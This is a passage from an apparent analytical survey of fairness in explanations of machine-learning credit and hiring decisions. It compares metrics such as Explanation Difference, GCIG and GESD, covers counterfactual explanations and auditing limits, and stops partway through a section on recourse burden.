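They describe counterfactual stability as the formal statement of conditional invariance, but a score can satisfy the first and violate the second. Changing only the sex on an application leaves part-time work unchanged, so the score with the 5-point deduction satisfies counterfactual stability. If part-time work is a proxy, however, that score violates conditional invariance.

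Conditional invariance does not imply distributional parity either. If income is relevant and men earn more on average, the original two-feature score satisfies conditional invariance but fails both distributional parity and Equal Treatment. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the men earn £44,000 on average and the women £36,000. Income then contributes an average of 2 × (44 − 40) = +8 points to men's scores and 2 × (36 − 40) = −8 points to women's.

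The bank could fix this by comparing each applicant's income with the average for their own sex, so that income contributions average zero in both groups. But for the same £40,000 income, a man would get −8 points and a woman +8, which violates process consistency and counterfactual stability. When groups differ in a feature, accurate explanations of a linear score can't satisfy these three axioms exactly unless the bank gives that feature no weight. Popoola and Sheppard call the five axioms minimal requirements, but a bank that lends on the basis of income may be unable to meet them all.

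### Comparing similar people

Nobody appears in a bank's records twice, once as a man and once as a woman. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the most similar person in the other group. Their metric works as follows:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the nearest match for each in the other group. Then do the same in the opposite direction, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Explain the model's prediction for everyone in the pairs, using SHAP.
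3. Measure how far apart the two groups' explanations are, using the maximum mean discrepancy.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times and calculate how often a shuffled discrepancy is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and the model counts as unfair if it is 0.05 or lower.

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(e_1, e_1')] + \mathbb{E}[k(e_2, e_2')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(e_1, e_2)]$$

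where $e_1$ and $e_1'$ are explanations from one group, $e_2$ and $e_2'$ are explanations from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high when two explanations are nearly the same. It is zero if explanations are as similar between the groups as within them. Unlike a comparison of averages, it can also detect differences in spread or shape.

Wang and colleagues tested the metric on eight real datasets and a synthetic one. For each, they built a fair neural network, using only features with little correlation to the group, and an unfair one, in which group membership clearly helped one group and hurt the other. The p-values were at most 0.012 for the unfair networks and close to 1 for the fair ones, except on the German loan data, where the fair network had a p-value of 0.525.

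A p-value close to 1 is mostly a result of the matching, so it is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. If two random sets of explanations come from the same distribution, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging about 0.5. Here each explanation has a close match in the other set, so the two real sets are more alike than almost any shuffled sets. The German figure of 0.525 is about what one would expect if the matching had no effect. Wang and colleagues give a compatible reason, which is that the test set of 200 people was too small to supply 100 close pairs. When they searched all 1,000 people, the matches became closer and the p-value rose to 0.708. They recommend drawing pairs from at least 1,000 people.

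The p-value also depends on the number of pairs. The unfair networks became easier to detect with more pairs, although the networks had not changed. It is therefore risky to rank two models by their p-values, or to treat a high p-value as proof that a model is fair.

To find the source of the unfairness, the team applied the same test to one feature at a time. On the income data, it always flagged sex and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". The test can catch a proxy like this because close matches do not exist. A married man's nearest match among the women will rarely be recorded as a husband. But poor matches also lowered the German score, so an auditor has to work out whether a difference comes from a proxy or from a shortage of similar people.

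Removing the flagged features and retraining made the networks' explanations more alike and their outcomes more equal, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. Adjusting the trained network to rely less on those features kept it closer to the original but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Changing only the group

Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, avoid the search for similar people by inventing them. They copy each person's record, change only the protected attribute, and explain both versions. They then add up the absolute differences between the two sets of contributions and average the totals over everyone:

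$$\text{EDiff} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_j |\phi_j(x_i \mid A=0) - \phi_j(x_i \mid A=1)|$$

For a linear score, this reveals nothing that the score itself would not. Suppose the bank adds a fixed number of points, $w_A$, for women ($A = 1$). The SHAP contribution of sex is $w_A(A - \mathbb{E}[A])$, and no other contribution depends on sex. Changing $A$ from 0 to 1 therefore changes the explanation by

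$$|w_A(1 - \mathbb{E}[A]) - w_A(0 - \mathbb{E}[A])| = |w_A|$$

and changes the score by the same amount. An auditor could skip the explanations, change the sex on an application and see how much the score moves. The same is true of any model in which the effect of sex is simply added to the effects of everything else.

Explanation Difference can add something when the effect of another feature depends on sex, as it does in the income-and-savings score. Suppose income and savings both average £40,000, half the applicants are women, and the three features are independent. For the two applicants with £60,000 of each, SHAP divides the 20 points above average like this:

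| | Income | Savings | Sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | +15 | +5 | 0 | +20 |
| Woman | +5 | +15 | 0 | +20 |

Changing the sex on either application leaves the score at 60, but the explanations differ by 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 points. The contributions always sum to the score minus the same average, so two explanations must differ by at least as much as their scores do. They can differ by more if some contributions rise while others fall.

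SHAP gives the man 5 points for savings, although the model ignores men's savings. SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be added, and in half of them savings comes before sex. Savings gets some credit in those orders because the man's sex, which determines whether the model counts his savings, is not yet known. Even the explanations that reveal the unequal treatment in this example therefore understate it.

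An ordinary test would soon show that the income-and-savings score treats men and women differently. A man with an income of £60,000 and savings of £20,000 scores 60 points, but would score 20 if the bank recorded him as a woman. Comparing explanations is most useful when such differences cancel out in nearly everyone's score, or when the auditor wants to know which features the bank treats differently.

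Germino and colleagues also trained a network to predict well while approving both groups equally often and keeping Explanation Difference low. They compared nine methods on nine datasets, each with ten random splits. The table shows average ranks for five of the methods, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). F1 measures predictive performance.

| Method | F1 | Demographic parity | Explanation Difference | Matched-pairs metric |
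|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 | 4.72 |
| Constraints on outcomes | 5.09 | 3.91 | 6.96 | 4.57 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.08 | 6.43 | 7.45 | 6.77 |
| Explanation Difference only | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 | 6.53 |
| All three goals | 4.15 | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.02 |

Training on Explanation Difference alone gave the best rank on that metric but the second-worst on the matched-pairs metric of Wang and colleagues, although both are supposed to measure procedural fairness. One possible reason is that a network trained to ignore sex relies more on proxies for it, which stay the same when only sex changes. Networks trained for all three goals did fairly well on everything.

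Germino and colleagues also report that a faster version of their three-goal method was the best choice for 59% of the possible ways to weight F1, demographic parity and Explanation Difference. The runner-up was best for 17%. This comparison favours the new method because none of its competitors had been trained to reduce Explanation Difference.

### Comparing whole groups

Wang and Wu (2024) proposed equalised explainability, which compares all the explanations given to one group with those given to another. According to the survey by Popoola and Sheppard, it uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to make the contributions in one group match those in the other. In the example where men earn £8,000 more on average, if incomes are otherwise distributed in the same way, the two groups' income contributions are 16 points apart. The method does not adjust for relevant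 features, so it measures a difference even though the bank gives equal credit for equal incomes.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) presents FairX, a training method that uses Integrated Gradients, which explains a prediction by comparing the case with a reference case. FairX explains each person's prediction twice, comparing the person once with the average man and once with the average woman among people with the same true outcome. It then scales both explanations to the same length and measures the distance between them. Training penalizes the average distance, called GCIG, along with prediction errors and unequal outcomes.

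For a linear score, this penalises something quite different from inconsistent treatment. Suppose that among people who repay their loans, men earn £46,000 on average and women £40,000. An applicant earning £60,000 gets 2 × (60 − 46) = 28 points for income in comparison with the average man, and 2 × (60 − 40) = 40 in comparison with the average woman. The difference is 12 points for every applicant, whatever their sex or income. The survey gives the general result. If $b_{y,0}$ and $b_{y,1}$ are the average features of the two groups among people with outcome $y$, the squared distance before scaling is

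$$\|w \odot (b_{y,1} - b_{y,0})\|_2^2$$

where $\odot$ means that each weight multiplies the difference in its own feature. The penalty therefore falls on every feature that has some weight and a different average in each group. The bank can reduce it by relying less on income, even if it already treats men and women with equal incomes alike.

FairX did reduce its own measure on all four test datasets, with little effect on prediction:

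| Dataset | GCIG | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| Reoffending | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Income | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The reoffending results look unreliable. An F1 score of 0.967 is implausibly high for these data, on which Wang and colleagues' networks reached 68% accuracy. One of the inputs may have revealed the outcome. The ordinary network's GCIG on the same data also differs between experiments, at 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a later test of the method's components.

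### Comparing stability

In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compare how stable the two groups' explanations are. They average a person's SHAP and LIME contributions to get an explanation, then add random noise to some features, replace others with their average values, and measure how much the explanation changes. If the average total change is $\Delta(x)$, the person's stability is $1/(1+\Delta(x))$. GESD is the absolute difference between the two groups' average stability.

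This metric does not compare the explanations' content. Under the income-and-savings score, men's explanations are as sensitive to changes in income as women's are to changes in savings, so GESD would be zero even though the bank applies a different rule to each sex.

It can also show a difference where the bank treats everyone alike. Under the two-feature score, replacing a person's income with the average of £40,000 changes the income contribution by 20 points for someone who earns £30,000, but not at all for someone who already earns £40,000. A group with more people far from the average will therefore seem to have less stable explanations.

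Popoola and Sheppard used an evolutionary search to choose a neural network's settings for accuracy, demographic parity and low GESD together. They compared it with reweighing, an older method that gives some training records more influence than others to offset bias in the data. Reweighing isn't designed to reduce GESD, but its GESD was as low or lower on all four datasets, at 0.01, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.007, against 0.01, 0.03, 0.004 and 0.01 for the search. However, the reweighing results came from a logistic regression, so the advantage may come from the simpler model.

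Whether the groups' stability differed significantly also depended on the explainer. On the recidivism data, the p-values were:

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Neural network chosen by the search | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Popoola and Sheppard take this as a reason to combine explainers, since one may detect a difference that another misses. But LIME found a difference for both models and SHAP found none for either, so the difference could just as well come from LIME as from the models.

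### Three models compared

The metrics disagree because they test different things. In the table below, "income or savings" scores men on income and women on savings. "One rule" is the original two-feature score, used where men earn £8,000 more on average. "One rule plus bonus" gives women 16 extra points, which exactly offsets the difference in average income. In all three cases, the distributions are symmetric and equally wide for both sexes. The only difference between the sexes is average income, which differs in the second and third cases.

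| What the auditor compares | Income or savings | One rule | One rule plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | No difference | Difference | No difference |
| Scores after changing only the sex | Difference | No difference | Difference |
| Explanation Difference | Difference | No difference | Difference |
| Explanations of matched pairs | Difference | No difference | Difference |
| Equalised explainability | Difference | Difference | Difference |
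| GCIG | Difference | Difference | Difference |
| GESD | No difference | No difference | No difference |

If income and debt are relevant, only the middle model satisfies conditional invariance. Explanation Difference, the matched-pairs metric, and the simple test of changing the sex and checking the score all identify it correctly. GCIG would wrongly flag it as unfair, and GESD would fail to detect the unequal treatment in the other two models.

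This casts doubt on the ratings in Popoola and Sheppard's survey, which grades nine metrics by how completely they capture conditional invariance. Only Explanation Difference, GCIG and MESD receive the top rating, "strong". Popoola and Sheppard devised GCIG and MESD themselves, along with GESD, which they rate "moderate". MESD extends GESD to smaller subgroups but still compares only stability. Two metrics from Zhao and colleagues, which compare the quality of explanations instead of their content, get the lowest rating.

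All these metrics assess the model through an explainer, which can make a consistent model look inconsistent or hide real inconsistency, particularly if the bank wants it to.

### Do fair outcomes bring fair reasons?

Some of this research suggests that fair outcomes and fair reasoning are only weakly related. Across 140 trained models, Popoola and Sheppard found a correlation of 0.24 between the equalized odds gap and GCIG, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. *MESD* likewise reports that methods designed to equalise outcomes did not make reasoning fairer.

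The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. On the reoffending data, five of the seven methods had the same outcome gap and the same F1 score, so there was little variation to correlate. GCIG can also be high for a model that treats similar people alike, so a weak correlation with GCIG does not show that outcomes are unrelated to consistent treatment.

Wang and colleagues found more agreement between fair explanations and fair outcomes. The demographic parity gap was below 0.10 for seven of their nine fair networks and above 0.10 for all nine unfair ones. But part of this agreement comes from how they built the networks. Leaving out features related to the group tends to equalise outcomes as well as explanations, and for four of the unfair networks the team resampled the data until the outcome gap exceeded 0.10. Removing the flagged features improved both kinds of fairness, which is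 better evidence of a link between them.

Germino and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, because they trained the same type of network for every combination of their three goals. The table shows average ranks among eight versions, including the faster version, which did about as well as the one trained for all three goals.

| Training goals | F1 | Demographic parity | Explanation Difference |
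|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2.07 | 6.67 | 7.28 |
| Parity | 6.11 | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| Explanations | 6.80 | 4.22 | 3.82 |
| Prediction and parity | 2.53 | 5.33 | 6.11 |
| Prediction and explanations | 3.50 | 5.65 | 5.32 |
| Parity and explanations | 6.67 | 2.90 | 2.08 |
| All three | 4.17 | 4.30 | 4.62 |

Training for parity alone produced more similar explanations than training for similar explanations alone, though those networks were useless for prediction. A model can trivially equalize both outcomes and explanations by giving everyone the same score. Among networks also trained to predict well, adding either fairness goal slightly improved the rank on the other. But networks trained for prediction and parity still had the second-worst rank on Explanation Difference.

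These findings are compatible if the relationship between fair outcomes and fair reasons depends on why outcomes differ. When a model favours one group directly or through a proxy, removing that advantage can make both outcomes and reasons fairer. But a model can also apply one rule to everybody and still produce unequal outcomes because the groups differ in relevant features. Wang and colleagues' ordinary network for the COMPAS data may be an example, since its demographic parity gap was 0.239 but its explanations for matched pairs did not differ significantly.

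In that second situation, closing the outcome gap can make the reasons less equal, as the 16-point bonus does. In a single trial on law school data, Germino and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.0003, but Explanation Difference was 0.43, partly because the model counted being male against applicants to offset their advantage on other features. The three-goal method had a slightly larger parity gap, 0.0027, and an Explanation Difference of 0.03. Germino and colleagues accept that correcting for social bias may require some difference in treatment, and aim for the smallest difference that achieves fair results. Someone who objects to any use of sex would reject even that small difference, while someone who cares mainly about equal admission rates might accept the adversarially debiased model.

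## Can an explanation of a biased model be both accurate and fair?

Suppose the bank's model counts each £1,000 of debt as 3 points against a man but 4 points against a woman. The score is 2 × income − 3 × debt for men and 2 × income − 4 × debt for women, and the pass mark is still 54. A man and a woman each earn £46,000 and owe £12,000. He scores 56 and gets the loan, while she scores 44 and does not.

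If half the applicants are women, the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £10,000, and the features are independent, the average score is 45. SHAP then explains the two decisions like this:

| | Income | Debt | Sex | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | +12 | −6.5 | +5.5 | +11 | 56 |
| Woman | +12 | −7.5 | −5.5 | −1 | 44 |

The explanations differ because the model treats the two people differently. The bank could make the explanations match by averaging the rows, which gives +12 for income, −7 for debt and nothing for sex. But those contributions lead to a score of 50, which is 6 points too low for the man and 6 too high for the woman, and implies that the bank refused them both. No other shared list would be right for both people, because accurate contributions have to add up to each person's own score, and the two scores differ.

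The same conflict can arise when two applicants get equal scores, as under the earlier rule that counted only income for men and only savings for women. The bank could avoid the conflict by being vague, or by sending everyone the whole rule, including any difference in how it treats men and women. A letter containing the whole rule would be accurate and the same for all applicants, so it would satisfy conditional invariance, but the bank would treat women no better than before. Matching explanations are therefore valuable mainly as a sign of equal treatment.

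Whether a new explainer can help depends on which kind of fairness someone demands:

| Demand | What a new explainer can do | When the model has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fidelity | Narrow the gap, and sometimes close it | When no readable explanation can follow the model's rule for one group |
| Fairness preservation | Reproduce the model's unfairness correctly | Never |
| Same explanation for like people | Remove differences that the explainer itself created | When the model treats like people differently |
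| Explanations independent of group | Very little without misreporting the model | When groups differ in a feature the model uses |
| Equal cost of acting | Offer each person the cheapest true option | When the cheapest option still costs one group more |
| Equal understanding | Use clearer wording and test it on readers | When the rule is too complicated to explain clearly |

An explanation of a biased model can therefore be accurate and fair in several of these senses. But if the model treats similar people differently, an accurate explanation can't be the same for each of them unless it omits that treatment or describes the rule for everyone. If the bank has to choose between an accurate explanation and a matching one, it should choose the accurate one. The woman can use an accurate letter to challenge the bank, and a false letter that matched a similar applicant's would deprive her of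 that evidence.

### Selecting among true explanations

An accurate explanation can still leave out the evidence she needs. At least three counterfactual explanations of the bank's refusal are true: she would have got the loan with £5,000 more income, with £2,500 less debt, or if she had been a man. A letter that gives only the first is accurate, and she could get a loan by acting on it, but she would not learn that the bank counts debt more heavily against women than against men.

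This problem affects any explanation that lists only some features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that highlighting the features considered most relevant means withholding others, and that the choice is more subjective than it looks. They also question the assumption that the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues' method relies on this assumption when it divides each change by the feature's typical spread. That may be a reasonable way to compare £5,000 of income with £2,500 of debt, but there is no obvious way to compare £5,000 with a change of sex. A rule to report the smallest change therefore doesn't determine which of the three explanations she should get.

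A bank can also hide the bias while trying to be helpful. Advice about getting a loan next time should mention only things the applicant can change, which excludes sex and race. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) observe that the features useful for contesting a decision tend to be useless as advice, and conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

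Huang and Grote also argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, even if it does not describe the smallest change that would have altered the decision. In their example, Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, the minimal change, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They think the second fact should entitle him to demand a review. They therefore reject Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal to require the explanation that best shows why the decision was made, which is meant to stop decision-makers from picking self-serving explanations. Race might have made the difference to a refusal without being the main reason for it.

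Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might favour only white men, so that changing just a Black woman's race or just her sex would still lead to a refusal, but changing both would not. With three protected attributes that each have two values, there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

### Explanations that answer the person asking

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) describe in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* what the bank would have to tell her. They start with three ways in which a counterfactual explanation is partial. It leaves out background conditions, such as that the applicant has no conviction for fraud. It does not list every set of conditions that would have led to a loan. It may also be one of several true explanations of the same case, which allows a provider to hide a bias without lying.

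In one example, a bank tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she earned €100,000. It does not mention that a man with her salary would have got the loan.

Asher and colleagues hold that people ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them. The surprise may come from a mistake, such as believing that €50,000 was enough, or from not knowing that some other feature mattered. A "fair and adequate" explanation is a set of counterfactuals that corrects the mistake or supplies the missing information, and also exposes any prejudicial factor that affected the person. The €100,000 answer may correct her mistake about income, but it does not expose the prejudicial factor.

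This notion of fairness differs from giving similar people the same explanation. Two women with identical finances may be surprised for different reasons, and then they should get different explanations. Someone also has to decide which factors count as prejudicial. Its advantage is that it applies directly to a biased model, because it requires the bank to reveal the bias instead of making the letters match.

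To find out how hard such an explanation is to get from an unwilling bank, Asher and colleagues treat the exchange as a game. The bank knows how its model behaves and the applicant does not. How long she needs depends on what she may ask:

| What the applicant may do | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Ask only for another, different explanation | Exponential |
| Also ask about features she names | Complete for polynomial local search |
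| Make a claim that the bank must correct or complete | Linear in the number of explanations she needs |

If she can only ask for another explanation, the bank can keep giving her irrelevant ones until it has none left. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations of features that the bank could change in an explanation. The danger is smaller if explanations have to be short, since only 210 of those combinations involve one or two features.

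Polynomial local search is a class of problems in which each step towards a solution is quick to check, but there may be a very large number of steps. The applicant's problem is "complete" for this class, which means it is as hard as any problem in it. That result applies to finding everything she needs to know, but if she already suspects sex discrimination, she can ask what the decision would have been if only her sex had been different, and one answer may be enough.

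The game in which the applicant can make a challenge is the easiest for her. She might claim that a salary of €50,000 is enough for a loan, and the bank would have to reply that it is enough for a man. Much of this gain comes from the rules, which require the bank to supply the missing fact. A duty to answer specific challenges therefore helps applicants more than a duty to provide further explanations of the bank's choosing.

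Huang and Grote reach a similar recommendation by a different argument. They would let people test a limited number of their own hypothetical cases on the model, with help from a case worker because people may not know what to ask. In one of their examples, Kyle Behm was rejected for low-skill service jobs, which led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests. He knew that he had bipolar disorder, but might not have realised that it was relevant to the test. The limit on questions protects privacy, since someone who could ask enough questions might be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. But some people will reach the limit before they find the evidence they need.

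### Reasons that cannot leave the bias out

Another option is to explain a decision by its sufficient reasons. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other features are. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

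If a sufficient reason contains no protected feature, the facts in it guarantee the decision whatever the person's sex or race, so the decision is not biased. Conversely, if the decision is not biased, the person's unprotected features are enough to guarantee it, and a minimal set of those features that still guarantees it is a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

The woman's income and debts do not guarantee a refusal, because a man with the same finances gets the loan. Any sufficient reason for refusing her must therefore include her sex. The bank could keep her sex out of its letter by choosing a true counterfactual that doesn't mention it, but not if it had to give a sufficient reason.

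Selection can still hide a bias that did not affect the decision in question. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Here are two of its applicants, both with good grades:

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons for admission | Is the decision biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who failed the exam and comes from a rich town | Good grades and being male; good grades and a rich town | Yes |
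| Lisa, who passed the exam and comes from a rich town | Good grades and the exam; good grades and a rich town | No |

The college can't explain Bob's admission without naming a protected feature. It can explain Lisa's by her grades and exam result, but that explanation, though true, doesn't reveal that the rule favours rich towns. A second theorem shows that a model is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Lisa's other sufficient reason contains one, so it would reveal the bias even though the college treated her fairly.

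Both theorems depend on which features are labelled as protected. If a postcode is a proxy for race but nobody has labelled it as protected, a sufficient reason that contains the postcode will not count as evidence of bias. Sufficient reasons can also be long and numerous. Asher and colleagues prefer counterfactuals partly because complete logical explanations may be too complex for people to understand.

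### Explainers that disagree

The bank can also choose which explainer to use. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting feature attributions for the same prediction in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

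Explainers sometimes differ even on whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP in case studies that included the German loan data. The methods showed similar patterns for features such as loan length and amount, but the direction or size of the effect sometimes differed for the same range of a feature's values. A bank might then be able to cite the same feature as a reason for refusal with one explainer and as a point in the applicant's favour with another.

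Two explanations can disagree without either being false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many methods compute different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same reference case before treating a conflict as a sign of instability. Even when the difference is only technical, it can determine which reasons an applicant is given.

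The choice of model has a similar effect. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for every case in a dataset. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings tended to agree between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

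Two models can make the same decisions on the available data and have different explanations that are both right, because the models may differ on cases outside the data. Suppose that every applicant who earns more than £50,000 owes less than £10,000, and everyone else owes more. A model that approves people for high income and one that approves them for low debt will make the same decisions for different reasons. They would disagree about someone with high income and high debt, but no such person has applied. When a bank chooses between equally accurate models, it also chooses which explanation applicants will receive.

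This freedom can be abused. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that explanations can make an unfair model look fair. Outsiders can rarely tell whether someone chose a true counterfactual because it makes the model look good. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues therefore favour fixing standard, reproducible procedures in advance over trying to detect abuse afterwards (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026).

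### Can an outside audit prove that a model is fair?

Popoola and Sheppard go further and claim that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They mean methods that can only submit cases to a model and observe its outputs. Their proposition is that every such method gives the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair one.

The proof sketch uses a model that matches a fair one on every case the auditor submits but behaves unfairly on real applicants. This shows that an auditor who has tested a finite number of cases and knows nothing else about the model can't rule out that it behaves differently on a case she did not test. She can prove unequal treatment with a single pair of applications that differ only in sex and get different decisions, but however many such pairs get the same decision, she can't conclude that unequal treatment never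 occurs.

An auditor can still gather useful statistical evidence. If she picks 1,000 real applications at random, changes only the sex on each, and finds that no decision changes, she can be 95% confident that such a change would affect fewer than about 0.3% of applications. This is not proof, but regulators accept statistical evidence for many other purposes. Her conclusion assumes that the model handles her test cases exactly as it would handle real ones, and the proof sketch removes that assumption. The sketch therefore supports requiring auditors to test the system in actual use, on cases it cannot distinguish from ordinary applications.

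The argument does not show that two models can agree on every possible input and still differ in fairness. Popoola and Sheppard define a fair explanation system by conditional invariance, which compares the explanations given to similar people. If the explainer gives each person the same explanation under both models, both models satisfy that definition or neither does. The overall mix of explanations could match even if individuals received different ones, but an auditor who knew who got which explanation would notice the difference.

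To call one of two such models unfair, we would need a different idea of fairness, one that concerns how a model computes its output. For example, a version of the bank's original score could first look up the applicant's sex, then compute 2 × income − 3 × debt for men and 2 × (income − 1.5 × debt) for women. The two formulas are equivalent, so the applicant's sex never changes the score. Some people would still object that sex should play no part in the calculation, as they might object to an official who checks every applicant's race and then ignores it. Others would reply that the model wrongs nobody because it treats nobody differently. Experiments on the model's outputs could not settle this dispute, because it is about what fairness means.

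Popoola and Sheppard also make the causal argument that, because each person in the data belongs to only one group, we never see what explanation the same person would have got in another. But an auditor who can query the model can change the sex on an application, as Explanation Difference does. That doesn't show how a woman's income, job or debts would have differed if she had been a man. As with counterfactual fairness, working that out requires assumptions about society, which can't be obtained by inspecting the model more closely.

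The survey later limits its claim to "most" post hoc tools and says that passing an audit gives only a lower bound on fairness. "A lower bound on unfairness" would be more accurate, because an audit can show that a model is at least as unfair as the cases it uncovers.

### Opening the model

An auditor who can inspect the model's internals may not have to rely on samples. Darwiche and Hirth's approach first converts a classifier into a logical circuit that makes the same decision on every input. Researchers have done this for some neural networks and certain probabilistic models. From a suitable circuit, a program can find the complete reason for a decision in time proportional to the circuit's size, even when the number of sufficient reasons is exponential. It can then check whether the decision is biased.

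This kind of access helps because it covers every possible input at once. It doesn't reveal a hidden motive, and two models that always make the same decisions would get the same verdict. It also requires a circuit of manageable size, which may not exist for a large network.

The bank could instead use a model that people can read directly. Popoola and Sheppard report that Rudin argued in 2019 for using decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems in high-stakes decisions, because everyone then gets an explanation of the same quality. Balagopalan and colleagues cite her related point that an explanation which imitates a model imperfectly is by definition wrong about some cases. A readable model can be explained without imitating it, so its explanations can have perfect fidelity for every group.

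Popoola and Sheppard rate such models as able to satisfy the first four of their five axioms by design, and the fifth, equal understanding, in part. But a readable model doesn't always satisfy them. The score that penalises women 4 points for debt and men 3 is readable, yet it violates the first two axioms. Its simplicity makes the discrimination easy to find and correct, but only for people who see the formula. If applicants get just a letter with the main reasons, the bank can still tell the woman to earn £5,000 more and leave out her sex. A readable model therefore solves the problem of fidelity but not of selection, unless the bank also publishes the rule or answers questions about it.

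Banks may refuse to publish a model because it is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof could let them prove a mathematical statement about the model while keeping it secret. *FairZK* (2025) applies this technique to fairness. Its system calculates a fairness measure from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a particular test dataset. For a model with 47 million parameters, it produced a proof in 343 seconds.

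Such a proof can establish more than an audit based on samples, but only about the chosen measure. It would also need assurance that the bank uses the same model for its actual decisions. A proof about the model does not cover the letters, so the woman would still need a way to find out why the bank refused her.

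## Should acting on an explanation cost every group the same?

A counterfactual explanation describes a different past, in which the applicant earned more or owed less. It becomes advice when she uses it to plan her next application. Even if every explanation is accurate, one group may find the advice harder to act on, because its members start further from approval or because the same change takes them more effort. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, give the example of an algorithm that advises all rejected students to retake a standardised test, which is harder for those who can't pay for tutoring and several attempts.

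### Burden

Burden averages the distances from a group's refused members to their counterfactuals. Suppose the bank refuses three men and three women, each of whom could get a loan by earning more:

| | Extra income each person needs | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Men | £4,000, £5,000, £6,000 | £5,000 |
| Women | £2,000, £3,000, £13,000 | £6,000 |

By this measure, the bank asks more of women, although two of the three women need less than any of the men.

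### Actions a person can take

A distance is only useful as advice if the person can cover it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restricted the search to changes that are open to the applicant. Nobody can become younger, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For a linear model $f$ and a refused person $x$, their method solves

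$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = \text{approve}$$

where $a$ is a set of changes and $A(x)$ contains the changes that this person could make. The solver either finds the cheapest set of changes or proves that none exists. By repeating the search, it can also produce a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset and suggest adding to refusal letters.

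To compare the difficulty of different changes, cost is defined as the largest change required in any one feature, measured in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means the applicant must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature.

Ordinary choices in building a model can greatly affect this cost. On credit card data, a stronger penalty on the number of features raised the median cost from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse, while the error rate hardly changed. Those people were stuck because one feature recorded whether they had ever defaulted. A bank could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

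In another test, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 or over. Both models approved 10% of people. The median cost for refused young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The researchers also found that costs could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model did not use sex as an input.

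Changes that would reverse a model's decision are not always improvements. One flipset (a list of such changes) for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1.

### Equal distance as a training goal

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, proposed to train models so that burden is about the same for each group. If $r(x)$ is the shortest distance from person $x$ to approval and $G_1^-$ and $G_2^-$ are the refused members of the two groups, the model should predict as well as possible while keeping

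$$\left|\frac{1}{|G_1^-|}\sum_{x \in G_1^-} r(x) - \frac{1}{|G_2^-|}\sum_{x \in G_2^-} r(x)\right| \le \epsilon$$

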